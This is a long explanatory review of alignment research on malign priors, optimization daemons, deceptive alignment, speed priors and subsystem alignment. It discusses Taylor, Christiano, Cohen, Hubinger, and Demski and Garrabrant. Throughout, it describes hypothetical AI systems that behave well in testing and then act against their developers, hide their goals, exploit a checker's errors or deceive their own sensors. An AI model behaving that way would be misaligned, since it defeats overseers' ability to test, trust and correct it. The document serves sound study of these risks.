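In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), Taylor looked for a predictor that would be safe even if the universal prior is malign, and used one example to work through a series of repairs. In the example, people give a predictor a string of bits recorded from a sensor and ask what comes next. The next bits will actually come from a person who sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year. An accurate prediction would give its users the results of that year of thought immediately. But they would also act on it long before the person came out, so a false prediction could do harm before anyone could check it.

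### Repairs and counter-attacks

A civilization inside a hypothesis can make the anthropic update, but ordinary Solomonoff induction cannot. Taylor's first proposed fix was to have the predictor make this update too, through some form of "naturalized induction". *Naturalized Induction*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes the field as emphasizing that an AI should have a realistic conception of nature and its own place in it. A naturalized predictor would consider all the physical predictors in the universe that have received the same string it has, and estimate what they receive next.

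Aliens could attack such a predictor by building more predictors. They would guess the string, feed it to each of their machines, and follow it with their own message. If they built 10,000 machines for every one that people build on a natural planet, the predictor on Earth would assign the aliens' message a probability of 99.99 per cent, and its users would read a text written to manipulate them.

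People might try to make the predictor ignore simulations. Taylor replied that the aliens could use real planets instead. There are many galaxies, so they could use some of them for "zoos", planets much like those on which life evolves naturally. Each zoo would have a real person in a real sealed room, and the aliens would use nanobots to influence what that person said. No test for simulation would help, because nothing in the zoo is simulated.

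The predictor would then be right about most of the rooms but wrong about the only one its users care about. A comment on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argued that hostile agents in such cases only indicate that people have not correctly specified what they want. That seems right here, since asking what usually follows this string is different from asking what this person will say. But recognizing the mistake does not fix it, because the rooms on Earth and in the zoos have produced the same string so far.

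Taylor next proposed weighting predictors by importance. A natural Earth may go on to influence a large part of the universe, whereas a zoo influences only what its keepers allow, so the predictor could give the most weight to the machines whose users have the most influence. This requires a measure, chosen in advance, of which parts of the universe matter. If the measure counted every region of space equally, for example, the aliens could give each zoo a huge region where nothing can live. Taylor was pessimistic because getting the measure right before being able to do induction at all looked very hard to her. Christiano was pessimistic too.

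A commenter, apparently Kosoy, pointed out that an agent with the right goals would not need a separate measure of importance. Suppose it believes there are 10,000 zoo copies, each with one unit of value at stake, and one natural copy with a billion units at stake. It should act as if it were the natural copy, even though it is almost sure it isn't. But the agent first needs the right goals, and the aliens can corrupt those too if it learns them by predicting a human teacher. Taylor also considered favouring programs that compute quickly, but did not expect the best-known version of that idea to work.

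### Using what the hypotheses agree on

The same commenter proposed two measures that would work together. The designers would first make the true hypothesis roughly as probable as the hostile ones. They could let every hypothesis refer to the predictor's own source code while adding almost nothing to its length. A non-hostile hypothesis could then locate its sensor with a short instruction such as "Find the place in the universe where this code exists." The designers might also let hypotheses refer to models of physics in the same way.

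In the invented count given earlier, the honest program needed 700 bits, including 200 to locate a camera, and the hostile one needed 550. If access to the source code meant that locating the camera took only 55 bits, the honest program would need 555 and would have a thirty-second of the hostile program's weight instead of one part in 2^150. When the two disagreed, the predictor would still give the true answer a probability of only about 3 per cent, but that would be enough to detect the disagreement.

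The AI would then learn its goals from the teacher while giving little weight to times when the hypotheses disagree about what the teacher will do. Hostile hypotheses would still have to limit their disagreements to a few occasions. If all the plausible hypotheses agree about the next ten months and disagree about the twelfth, the AI can learn what the teacher wants to achieve by month ten. It would learn mostly instrumental goals, such as gaining knowledge or money that will be useful later.

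Someone, probably Taylor, replied that this was a decent approach if users were content with instrumental goals and used a bootstrapping procedure, in which one system helps to produce the next. But it would not give them an answer from the sealed room, because the hypotheses would differ on that prediction. The users would have to wait for the person to come out.

### Predictors that can decline to answer

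The reply also compared the proposal to "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a learner that must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", after which it receives the correct answer. A single inaccurate prediction counts as failure, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must be limited.

The simplest version keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all predict the same answer for a new case, the learner gives that answer. If any two differ, it requests the correct answer, which eliminates at least one of them. Starting with 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, the learner never gives a wrong answer and makes at most 999 requests, after which only the true hypothesis would remain.

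Li and colleagues gave the example of a bar where one customer starts fights and another stops them, so a fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. With 20 customers there are more than a million possible groups, but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. An owner who asks whether a fight broke out only when the pairs not yet ruled out give different predictions will need fewer than 380 answers to predict every other evening correctly.

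Never making a mistake can require many more answers, however. Suppose the hidden rule is that certain items on a list of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure can learn the rule with at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^20, or about a million, answers. Random behaviour adds further questions, and people in sealed rooms are not perfectly predictable. Even to estimate the bias of a coin to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the method needs 185 tosses.

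Hostile hypotheses pose a worse problem because they can predict correctly until a moment they choose. Most wrong hypotheses make errors early, and if each answer eliminated half of them, 100 answers would reduce 2^100 hypotheses to one. In a discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which Cohen posted in 2021, a commenter who was evidently Christiano described the worst case for hostile hypotheses. Each one disagrees with the others on a different decision, but they all make the same catastrophic prediction on one unknown decision. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time, and most answers eliminate just one hypothesis.

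A person could answer the questions needed for 999 hostile hypotheses, though it would be tedious. With 2^100 hypotheses, the learner would need about 10^30 answers. Someone answering one question a second, nonstop for 80 years, would give about 2.5 billion, or roughly 2^31. The learner would still be guaranteed never to err, but it would be useless because it would ask questions for as long as it ran.

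### Why Taylor moved on

Taylor had hoped to apply this kind of learning to advanced AI. Taylor (2016), which set out MIRI's machine-learning agenda, made "inductive ambiguity identification" the first of its eight research topics. The aim was a system that recognises when its training data do not determine the answer. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs, which would ideally ask a person about a wild cat instead of guessing.

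The same talk identified two obstacles. KWIK methods worked only for very simple classes of hypotheses, and they assumed that the true hypothesis was one of those the learner considered. The real universe won't be, because a hypothesis has to fit inside the learner. MIRI tried replacing this assumption with a weaker one, called a grain of truth. If P is the unknown correct prior and Q is the learner's, then for every possible rule f:

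Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

With k = 1,000, the learner must give a probability of at least 0.05 per cent to a rule that deserves 50 per cent. The learner's prior can be badly wrong, but it can't nearly rule out something that is likely to be true. Early results suggested that a system meeting this condition could do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in at least some cases. The condition does not remove the difficulty with hostile hypotheses, because k may be 2^100.

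By June 2017, Taylor had stopped working on the agenda. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, she wrote that her work on ambiguity looked like a dead end in retrospect, though she wasn't highly confident. She had chosen the agenda's problems because they were important and might be solvable. She thought MIRI's more abstract problems had gone better because researchers began with a strong intuition that a solution existed. She had also come to think that benign induction was philosophically as well as mathematically hard. She couldn't say what the premises or conclusion of a satisfying proof that a predictor was safe would be.

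### A theorem about imitation

Four years later, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gave a proof for a narrower task, learning to act as a particular person would. Its system can always hand a decision back to that person. Earlier theorems about imitation had assumed that the learner's environment could be reset, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. The new proof also covers environments that can't be reset.

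The imitator assigns weights to many models of the person and updates the weights whenever the person acts. Before each decision, it ranks the models by weight and considers only those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the person to decide.

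Suppose an honest model predicts a 99 per cent chance that the person will approve a payment and a 1 per cent chance that they will refuse it. A hostile model reverses these figures. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it approves 1 per cent of the time, refuses 1 per cent of the time, and asks the person the remaining 98 per cent. The hostile model can make the imitator ask more often, but it can't raise the chance of the imitator refusing without asking above the honest model's 1 per cent.

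The total chance of a refusal still rises slightly above 1 per cent, because the person will also refuse 1 per cent of the time when asked. It comes to 1.98 per cent. As long as the true model is among those the imitator takes seriously, no action can become more than twice as likely on a single decision. These increases can compound over many decisions, so the proof also has to limit how often the imitator asks. If w is the true model's initial weight and A is the number of possible actions, then:

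Expected sum of (chance of asking)³ ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, asking must become rarer over time, though it may never stop. The chance that the true model is always among those taken seriously is at least 1 − α/w. If it is always among them, the proof limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge.

The proof works only if the true model of the person is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admitted is often unrealistic. The comparison of the imitator's effects with the person's also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The designers must set α well below w without knowing w, and the paper gives no general method for choosing α.

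The guaranteed limits are also very weak. Suppose there are two actions, the true model's starting weight, w, is one in a million, and α is a hundredth of that. The true model then has at least a 99 per cent chance of always staying in consideration, but the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10^31. If the designers keep α at a hundredth of w, halving w multiplies this limit by 16. With the same figures, the limit on a disaster's probability falls below 100 per cent only if the person's own chance of causing it is under about 1 in 10^(16 billion).

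In practice the imitator may do much better than the theorem guarantees. The paper's toy example is a travel agency with three clients who leave if restaurant recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee it was copying. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. If the models all began with equal weight, the theorem would allow a sum of about 2 × 10^50. But none of these models was hostile, so the example shows how fast the imitator eliminates ordinary errors and provides little evidence about hostile models.

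### How large the hostile share might be

In the discussion of Cohen's post, someone who was apparently Kosoy sketched a cheaper method for people who behave predictably. Suppose the designers know that hostile hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, and that the true one has a weight of at least δ. The predictor answers only if one option leads the other by more than ε, so that hostile hypotheses could not have reversed the result, or if every remaining hypothesis supports it. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly proportional to:

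log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is one in 1,000 and δ is one in a million, this is about 1,000 questions, compared with up to a million if every disagreement between any two hypotheses triggers a question. The number of questions now depends mainly on how far the hostile hypotheses outweigh the true one, rather than on the true one's initial probability.

Christiano accepted the sketch for predictable people, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. He argued that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended model were 100 bits longer than an effective hostile one. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter. A hostile model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to give a wrong one, so the part that computes the right answer should be a shorter model by itself.

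Christiano replied that a part can take more space to describe than the whole, as when a short program generates a longer one and runs it. He added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need a special imitator, because they could use the simplest model. Cohen agreed and said he mainly expected this to be the case, but worked on the problem in case it wasn't. Cohen's theorem is therefore least useful in the situation that worries Christiano most, where the hostile models are far simpler than the true one.

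Another commenter objected that Cohen's assumptions excluded the problem, since developers train neural networks and can't guarantee that one will reason like an ideal Bayesian. Others replied that in the theorem, Bayesian updating is the search, and the models it weighs may be hostile optimizers. The critic accepted this, but still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from ideal updating. Christiano argued that efficient training probably produces one network that runs most of the time, so comparing it with enough alternatives could multiply the computation needed for every answer. He also asked whether waiting for a person to answer would be safe if all the well-behaved systems stopped to ask at the same moment.

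### Whether an imitator needs the protection

The research agenda in *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists a hidden optimiser among the reasons a model might do well in training and then act unsafely. Cohen and Hutter, in the later paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a hidden optimiser is unlikely to make a good imitator of people cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people extremely poorly.

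Cohen and Hutter also answered an argument they trace to Yudkowsky. A very good predictor must decide what to think about, so it may contain a part that makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. That part might realise that it could predict better if it first took over the world's computers. They replied that the part's decisions have only ever affected a calculation inside the machine. The simplest theory that fits this experience is that they affect nothing else, at least until the calculation ends. To believe that its decisions affect the outside world, the part would need a more complicated theory of how they do so, and no past case would support it.

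This is a good reason to doubt that a part which learns only from its own experience would plan a takeover. It is less convincing if the part can reason about computers as people do, since a system that imitates engineers must represent much of what engineers know about hardware. The broader argument also relies on the imitator being good at its task, but a hostile hypothesis would imitate a person extremely well on every decision except the one where it chose to deviate.

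## Would preferring small or fast programs keep daemons out?

Cohen's imitator requests help when hostile models disagree with the rest, but developers might instead choose a criterion on which hostile programs score badly. Such programs can score well under the universal prior, partly because it has no penalty for the time needed to simulate a whole universe. In *Open question*, posted in 2018, Christiano blamed this problem on "too much compute". He suspected that a search selecting only for efficient computation would find no daemons.

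### The smallest circuit

Christiano asked about Boolean circuits, networks of gates that each combine a few bits, for instance by outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. A circuit has no loops, so each gate runs only once per evaluation. A short program can repeat an instruction a trillion times, but a circuit that does the same work may need about a trillion gates. Preferring circuits with fewer gates therefore penalises computation as well as complexity.

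He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour to a given accuracy, could be a daemon. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to conclude that it should predict well, because only good predictors survive, and 100,000 gates to make the prediction. Replacing the first 1,000 gates with a fixed "yes" leaves a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and can't decide to stop, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit.

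As in Taylor's rocket model, the computation that solves the problem must be somewhere inside the daemon. Christiano thought his version was easier than hers, because the smallest circuit must be at least as small as any circuit made by extracting that computation, even by a method nobody could find in practice.

Christiano named two obstacles to a proof. One was the lack of a clear definition of a daemon. A commenter tried defining it as a circuit that optimizes more than its problem requires, but saw that this would not work. The smallest circuit that predicts a strong chess player fairly well might leave out the player's random slips, because storing them takes gates. It would then play better chess than the player, so it would count as a daemon under this definition. Christiano expected better concepts to come from working on the proof itself.

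The other obstacle was obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can feasibly tell which part does what. If a daemon's gates are scrambled this way, no efficient procedure can find and remove the 1,000 unnecessary ones. A reader objected that the procedure needn't be efficient, since the proof requires only that a smaller circuit exists. That is correct, but the proof still has to show that one does exist. Trying every smaller circuit in turn would succeed only if one of them worked.

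Christiano didn't think the answer mattered much for its own sake, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. He chose the problem because the intuition was unusually clear and he hoped working on it would produce useful ideas.

### Charging for time

A milder way to discourage long computations is the speed prior, which Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed as a basis for predictions that a computer could actually calculate. In the version that writers on daemons discussed, a program of length L that runs for t steps has this weight:

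Weight = 2^−L / t

Cost in bits = L + log₂ t

Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of length. The lengths below are invented:

| | Honest program | Hostile, 60 bits shorter | Hostile, 40 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 700 bits | 640 bits | 660 bits |
| Running time | 2^30 steps | 2^80 steps | 2^80 steps |
| Penalty for time | 30 bits | 80 bits | 80 bits |
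| Total cost | 730 bits | 720 bits | 740 bits |

Running time adds 50 bits more to the hostile programs' totals than to the honest program's. The hostile program that is 60 bits shorter than the honest one still wins by 10 bits, which gives it 1,024 times the honest program's weight. The one that is only 40 bits shorter loses by 10 bits. At a billion steps a second, the honest program would finish in about a second and the hostile ones in about 38 million years, so even the hostile program that wins is useless in practice. Counting gates would put the hostile programs at a much greater disadvantage, because a circuit for 2^80 steps of work might need about 2^80 gates.

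In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor did not expect the speed prior to stop the aliens who build zoos. A hypothesis about zoos could use abstract reasoning about how likely Earth is to be in one, instead of simulating the large universe around them, and such reasoning can be both short and fast. If the hostile program took 2^35 steps instead of 2^80, its time penalty would be only 5 bits larger than the honest program's.

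A commenter asked, reasonably, how a program could predict what the aliens would make the sensor record without simulating them. Taylor would have to reply that the program can estimate roughly what such aliens would want it to record. Nobody has shown that a program can do this with little enough computation.

Taylor also reported Christiano's remark that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same parameters in many places, as when an image network applies one edge detector to every part of a picture. She noted that a large enough network with weight sharing could run Conway's Game of Life, and might therefore have the same problem as Solomonoff induction. Such a network needs to learn the rule only once to run a million cells for 1,000 steps. Without sharing, training would have to set the parameters correctly in a billion separate places,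 which severely penalizes extra computation. Taylor wondered whether a similar argument could cover networks with weight sharing.

### Searching for an answer or storing it

In his July 2018 post *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, Abram Demski tried to show that daemons can't dominate the speed prior. He called his argument "very fake" but hoped it would inspire real mathematics. The argument assumes that a program can be intelligent only by trying possibilities one after another, or by containing advice that shortens this search.

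Suppose the answer to a problem is 40 bits long. A program that stores the answer gets a 40-bit penalty for length. A program that searches for it tries up to 2^40 possibilities and gets a 40-bit penalty for time. If the second program contains 15 bits of good advice, it has to try only 2^25 possibilities, so its penalty is 15 bits for length and 25 for time, again 40 in total. Searching never has a smaller penalty than storing the answer, so a daemon that solves the problem by searching can be at most as probable as a program that contains the solution. Demski recognised that "at most equally likely" was a rather sad conclusion.

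A commenter gave a counterexample from algebra. A program could solve a system of equations in 100 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, by trying up to 2^100 combinations. But Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, needs only about a million steps, and its instructions are the same length however many unknowns there are. A million steps add 20 bits to a program's penalty, so for a large enough system this program has a far smaller total penalty than one that stores the answer. If planning has shortcuts like this, a daemon that uses them can be more probable than the stored solution.

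Demski had anticipated the difficulty. He thought his argument might show that the daemon problem is worst if some kinds of intelligence don't reduce to search and nobody knows all of them. A commenter thought this was the most likely case, since AI systems already used methods other than brute-force search, such as logic and gradient descent.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

Wei Dai commented on *Open question* that natural selection seemed to have the opposite problem to Solomonoff induction, too little computing power instead of too much. People could not have worked out how to pursue genetic fitness directly, so they evolved goals that were useful steps towards it. The smallest circuit that reproduced as well as humans did in ancestral conditions would probably have such goals too, and it would keep pursuing them in new conditions where they no longer helped it reproduce.

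Christiano agreed and divided daemons into two kinds. An upstream daemon pursues something that used to lead to the outcome the search selected for, as a taste for sugar once led to more descendants. A downstream daemon pursues something that the selected outcome leads to, so it produces that outcome only as a means. The delivery firm's route planner is a downstream daemon because it plans cheap routes so that it can keep running.

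He accepted that his argument about circuits plausibly applies only to downstream daemons. The argument relies on removing the step in which a daemon works out why it should do the task, and a creature that simply likes sugar has no such step. Saving gates could even produce an upstream daemon. For example, if a creature wants sugar only because it wants descendants, removing that reasoning but keeping its conclusion would leave a smaller creature that simply wants sugar.

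Christiano had usually thought upstream daemons much more likely than downstream ones. He also thought them much easier to deal with, because developers can try a wide range of situations and see where the behaviour goes wrong. For example, giving the sugar-lover ice cream would reveal the problem. Developers still need to understand which situations to try, but an upstream daemon doesn't try to hide its goals from them.

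A downstream daemon looks for the first chance to act against its developers without being caught. Its behaviour changes when it first has enough power to take control, and developers can't safely give it that power in a test. More tests may only give the daemon more occasions to behave well.

Dai observed that MIRI seemed much more concerned about upstream daemons, the only kind described on Arbital's page. Christiano replied that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. For example, a system that pursues the wrong thing might realize that its developers would change it if they noticed, and so start behaving well. Without this second stage, he found it hard to see why anyone would be so pessimistic about wider testing. Dai suggested another reason for pessimism, that developers might find a failure they didn't know how to fix and less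 careful projects might overtake them in the meantime.

Christiano thought developers might eventually test for some conditions they could not create. A system that behaves badly only on certain inputs must recognise them, so the difficult inputs are easy to recognise but hard to produce. He imagined a model that kills everyone if it receives an edict signed by the pope. Developers can't forge the signature, but if they could find the part of the model that checks it, they could see what the model would do if the check succeeded. This might also expose a downstream daemon, but only if they understood the model well enough to find the condition that would trigger the daemon's bad behaviour.

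Christiano warned that real cases can be complicated mixtures of the two kinds. He wasn't sure he had drawn the right distinction.

### Problems that already contain an opponent

Some commenters doubted that small circuits were safe even from downstream daemons. One imagined training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. A good predictor of a hostile player must contain something like that player, so even the smallest one contains an adversary. But the trainer asked for a model of the opponent, so the commenter added a further step.

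Suppose the opponent knows that the early games are for training and later ones will be different. In the early games, it imitates a weaker player, chosen so that the best strategy against that player is as easy as possible to exploit later. In poker, it might fold whenever anyone bets heavily. The trainer learns to bluff every time and wins money until the real games begin and the opponent starts calling the bluffs. The smallest circuit that predicted the early games contains the opponent's imitation of a weak player, and the trainer loses by relying on it.

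Another commenter described a circuit that runs any program it receives. Even if the circuit is small, it will contain a reasoner with goals when it runs a program that simulates a human being.

Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude such cases by assuming that the problem is "generic", with no goal-directed reasoner already inside it. That assumption is reasonable if he wanted to know whether the search for small circuits adds a daemon of its own. It is less reassuring for developers, because a system that has to predict people will often encounter people with plans. As the first commenter noted, the problem remains for AI alignment even if the trainer asked for the adversary.

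### Hubinger's construction

In September 2019, Evan Hubinger answered Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, part of his research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. He used the idea of deceptive alignment from the paper that Hubinger and colleagues had published that June. A deceptively aligned model performs well in training because this gets it selected, which makes it a downstream daemon. His argument has two assumptions:

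1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score works by searching for a good model and then running it.
2. On at least one of those tasks, the model it finds is deceptive.

Hubinger combined the tasks into one. At the start, chance picks one of the original tasks, each with the same probability, and the circuit then performs it under its usual rules and rewards. Therefore:

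Expected score on the combined task = average score on the original tasks

A circuit reaches the required score on the combined task if and only if it does so on the original set, so the smallest such circuit is the same in both cases. By the second assumption, this circuit runs a deceptive model whenever the random choice is the bad task. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest solution behaves deceptively.

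Hubinger supported the first assumption with the task of classifying an image from a set of labelled examples supplied with it. A circuit that stored the answers would grow with each new set, like the table of maze routes, but a learning algorithm would not. People already use learning algorithms for such tasks.

The second assumption depends on the difference between searching quickly and searching for something fast. A circuit with few gates to spare for its inner search will settle for a model that is easy to find, even if a faster one exists. Hubinger expected such a search to favour simple models at least to some extent. If simple models tend to be deceptive, as he and Christiano believed of the simplest ones, penalising computation in the outer search doesn't remove the danger.

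One reader pointed out that the proof uses neither the meaning of "deceptive" nor the fact that the circuit searches. It would work just as well for circuits that print a French poem on one of the tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general and said the story about search was there to make the assumptions plausible. The proof is therefore valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the two assumptions hold.

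Another reader doubted the first one, arguing that if the smallest circuit contains no unnecessary computation, it should contain only the results of a search, not the search itself. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He thought it would be hard to do better than gradient descent for a large enough collection of these functions. The reader agreed that storing every answer would fail for an infinite collection, but still expected good rules of thumb to beat general-purpose learning.

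Hubinger's example supports the idea that a small circuit may contain a search. But that search looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, so it considers only numbers, not programs that could plan or deceive. His argument requires a circuit that searches over a set of programs that includes planners, and the example doesn't show that such a circuit would ever use the fewest gates.

Christiano later called the argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He then asked whether the deception comes from the search for small circuits or from the inner search. If it comes from the inner search, developers might be able to make that search safe as well. A human judge assessing long-range forecasts, who knows that a model found by a safe search is more trustworthy, will give that model's forecasts higher marks, which would push training towards safe inner searches.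 Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether this would work, but he didn't want Hubinger's counterexample to discourage people from using penalties on computation.

### Later attempts

Hubinger called the remaining difficulty "forwarding the guarantee", which means finding a criterion that makes the winning program apply the same criterion in its own searches. In December 2022, *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* called this the central problem and reviewed attempts to solve it. James Lucassen had considered circuits in which each gate's output may go to only one place. That should prevent a small circuit from containing an oversized part, but it also means a result must be recomputed for each use, and the review judged such circuits too limited for interesting problems. Lucassen's simple model of inner searches didn't lead to a solution either. These failures give some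 support to Hubinger's worry, but they don't establish his assumptions.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (April 2022) makes the strongest case against his conclusion. It expresses some doubt about his proof and compares three programs. An honest program stores the developers' goal and pursues it. A fast deceptive program stores the same goal but also checks whether it is still in training. This check makes it slightly longer and slower than the honest program, so a search that prefers small or fast programs would favour the honest one. A slow deceptive program saves space by storing only a very simple goal of its own, but on every task it has to work out again what the developers want and why it should comply. It is shorter than the honest program but slower, so which of the two the search favours depends on how heavily it penalises time.

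The ordinary speed prior may not penalise a slow deceptive program heavily enough. Suppose storing the developers' goal takes 30 bits, and working it out again doubles the running time. The deceptive program is 30 bits shorter, and its extra running time adds only 1 bit to its penalty, so the prior favours it by 29 bits. The post therefore proposes a harsher penalty, in which developers start with very little thinking time and increase it only until the system performs well. It offers what it calls a vague intuition that storing a fact usually takes less computation than rediscovering it. Paul Colognese's *Deception?*, from July 2022, also argued that favouring fast programs may disfavour deceptive ones. According to the December review, he preferred a penalty on average running time to one on the maximum. If the hardest question needs a million steps and an easy one needs 10,000, a limit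 of a million leaves 990,000 steps for scheming on the easy question.

Hubinger remained sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (March 2022), although he thought that favouring speed would probably make systems safer on balance. One of his concerns was that a strong preference for speed could select programs that do badly on new cases. For example, a system might learn to predict 100 bouncing balls that mostly hit their neighbours during training. Checking every pair for collisions takes 4,950 checks per step, while checking only six neighbours for each ball takes about 300. The faster program does well in training but fails once the balls mix.

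He also pointed out that memory weakens the penalty on deception. A program that can keep notes from one task to the next needs to work out what its developers want only once, and after that it only has to look up the answer. The April post acknowledged that its argument fails in this case and recommended that developers avoid giving systems such memory.

In a 2023 report on scheming AIs, Joe Carlsmith still treated the extra reasoning that schemers must do as the main argument against expecting them, among arguments based on the trained model's properties. But standard neural networks run for a fixed number of layers, so ordinary training doesn't reward a network for finishing early. Developers who want a speed prior would have to add a penalty for longer computation, and they don't know how strong to make it.

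## What is subsystem alignment, and where does Goodhart's law come in?

Penalties on size and running time are meant to keep hostile optimizers out of a particular search. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treated such optimizers as one case of a wider problem, which is that any agent made of parts may contain parts that work against it. They called the task of preventing this "subsystem alignment". They first published the work online in late 2018 and revised it substantially in 2020.

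### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant explained the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold the entire game, and because he isn't in it, he never has to think about his own brain. Emmy is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she is trying to change, with no clear boundary between them, and her mind is too small to hold an accurate model of it. She can study and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

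Theorists have a good account of Alexei in AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It weights possible environments as the universal prior does and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant knew of no comparable theory for Emmy.

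AIXI's formula picks the best of all possible actions, however much calculation that requires. Emmy has to divide the calculation into smaller tasks for her parts. Each task needs a test of success, and passing that test is seldom exactly what Emmy wants.

### Parts with different goals

The simplest example in *Embedded Agency* is an agent with two parts. The epistemic part forms beliefs about the world, and the instrumental part chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable than the epistemic part, the easiest way to do well by that measure may be to deceive the epistemic part. For instance, a cleaning robot could hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of its own camera.

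The epistemic part can also be too strong. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post *Subsystem Alignment*, Garrabrant imagined an epistemic part that slightly falsifies its map of the world so that the rest of the agent gives it more control, then uses that control to destroy anything surprising and make the world easier to predict. He considered this unrealistic because nobody would build an epistemic part that way. David Manheim gave the more ordinary example of a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour would injure or kill them. The car should not collect data to find out.

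Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the two-part agent's main flaw was that its epistemic part couldn't observe the agent's own actions. If it could, it would know about the photograph. Letting it observe those actions fixes this design, but Shah accepted that parts with different goals may still compete.

### Parts of unequal strength

Garrabrant had already named one weakness of such designs in *Robustness to Scale* (2018). He wanted a proposal for safe AI to keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's abilities change. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to get around its restrictions, robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the AI being nearly perfect, and robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on the AI's parts being similarly powerful.

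His example of the third kind was an AI in which one part, the planner, suggests plans and another, the checker, looks for problems in them. Suppose the checker wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the planner suggests 100 harmful plans at random, the chance that any gets through is about 1 per cent. If it can search a million harmful plans for ones that the checker will approve, it will find about 100. The checker's error rate is the same in both cases, but a planner with a stronger search can exploit the errors.

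A reader of Garrabrant's post, adamShimi, doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the other two, since developers often train both parts by the same method and have no reason to expect a large difference in ability. That is a fair point about general ability, but the suggester may still have the easier job, because it needs to find only one flaw that matters in the checker. Demski and Garrabrant concluded that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own parts unless it has a strong reason to think it always can.

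### Optimizers built on purpose

An agent may create parts with narrower goals because it has no other efficient way to solve a problem. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that builds houses should not create a helper whose only goal is the best possible staircase, since that staircase might leave no room for a kitchen. The helper should aim for stairs that suit the whole house. But if it has to understand everything about houses to do that, the agent has created a second house-builder inside itself and saved no work.

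A short reference back to the main goal, which Demski and Garrabrant called a pointer, might avoid this duplication. For example, the agent could tell the helper to build whatever stairs the agent would approve, but the helper might then aim to win approval rather than to build good stairs. They asked how an agent could, without passing on its whole goal, tell a part to do a task rather than to convince the rest of the agent that it was doing the task.

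Shah replied that a helper need not pursue its subgoal without limit. It could work for a fixed time, choose from a restricted set of actions, or use only familiar methods. When he writes a post, he tries to write a good one without thinking about his wider goals, but he doesn't polish every sentence forever. nostalgebraist added that engineers already manage many imperfect measures without any advance in philosophy. One of nostalgebraist's own models only chose which items to show a user. Even a superhuman AI in its place could do little harm if it had no other output.

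Manheim answered that the difficulty doesn't depend on how clever the part is, because the agent still can't give it the full goal. That is true, but an incomplete goal matters much less when the part can only choose what appears on a screen. Such limits will be harder to impose on a part that designs buildings or writes software for the agent to run. Demski and Garrabrant thought that parts designed by hand might not be very hard to align, if designers first learned to delegate safely.

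### Optimizers found by search

An agent will eventually have divided a problem as far as it knows how and will have to try things. Programmers already find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system themselves. Demski and Garrabrant, like Yudkowsky, thought that a powerful enough search might return an optimizer. In 2018 they called such optimizers "optimization daemons" or "inner optimizers", and later changed the term to "mesa-optimizers", according to their *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”*.

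They also gave a reason to expect the inner goal to differ from the outer one. An inner optimizer would save no work by repeating the outer search, so it will tend to have a goal that is easier to pursue. If the outer search's goal is pizza, the inner optimizer's goal may be kneading dough and chopping ingredients. The argument is only suggestive, because an optimizer can simplify its methods without simplifying its goal. A chess player, for example, may count pieces to judge a position while still aiming to win.

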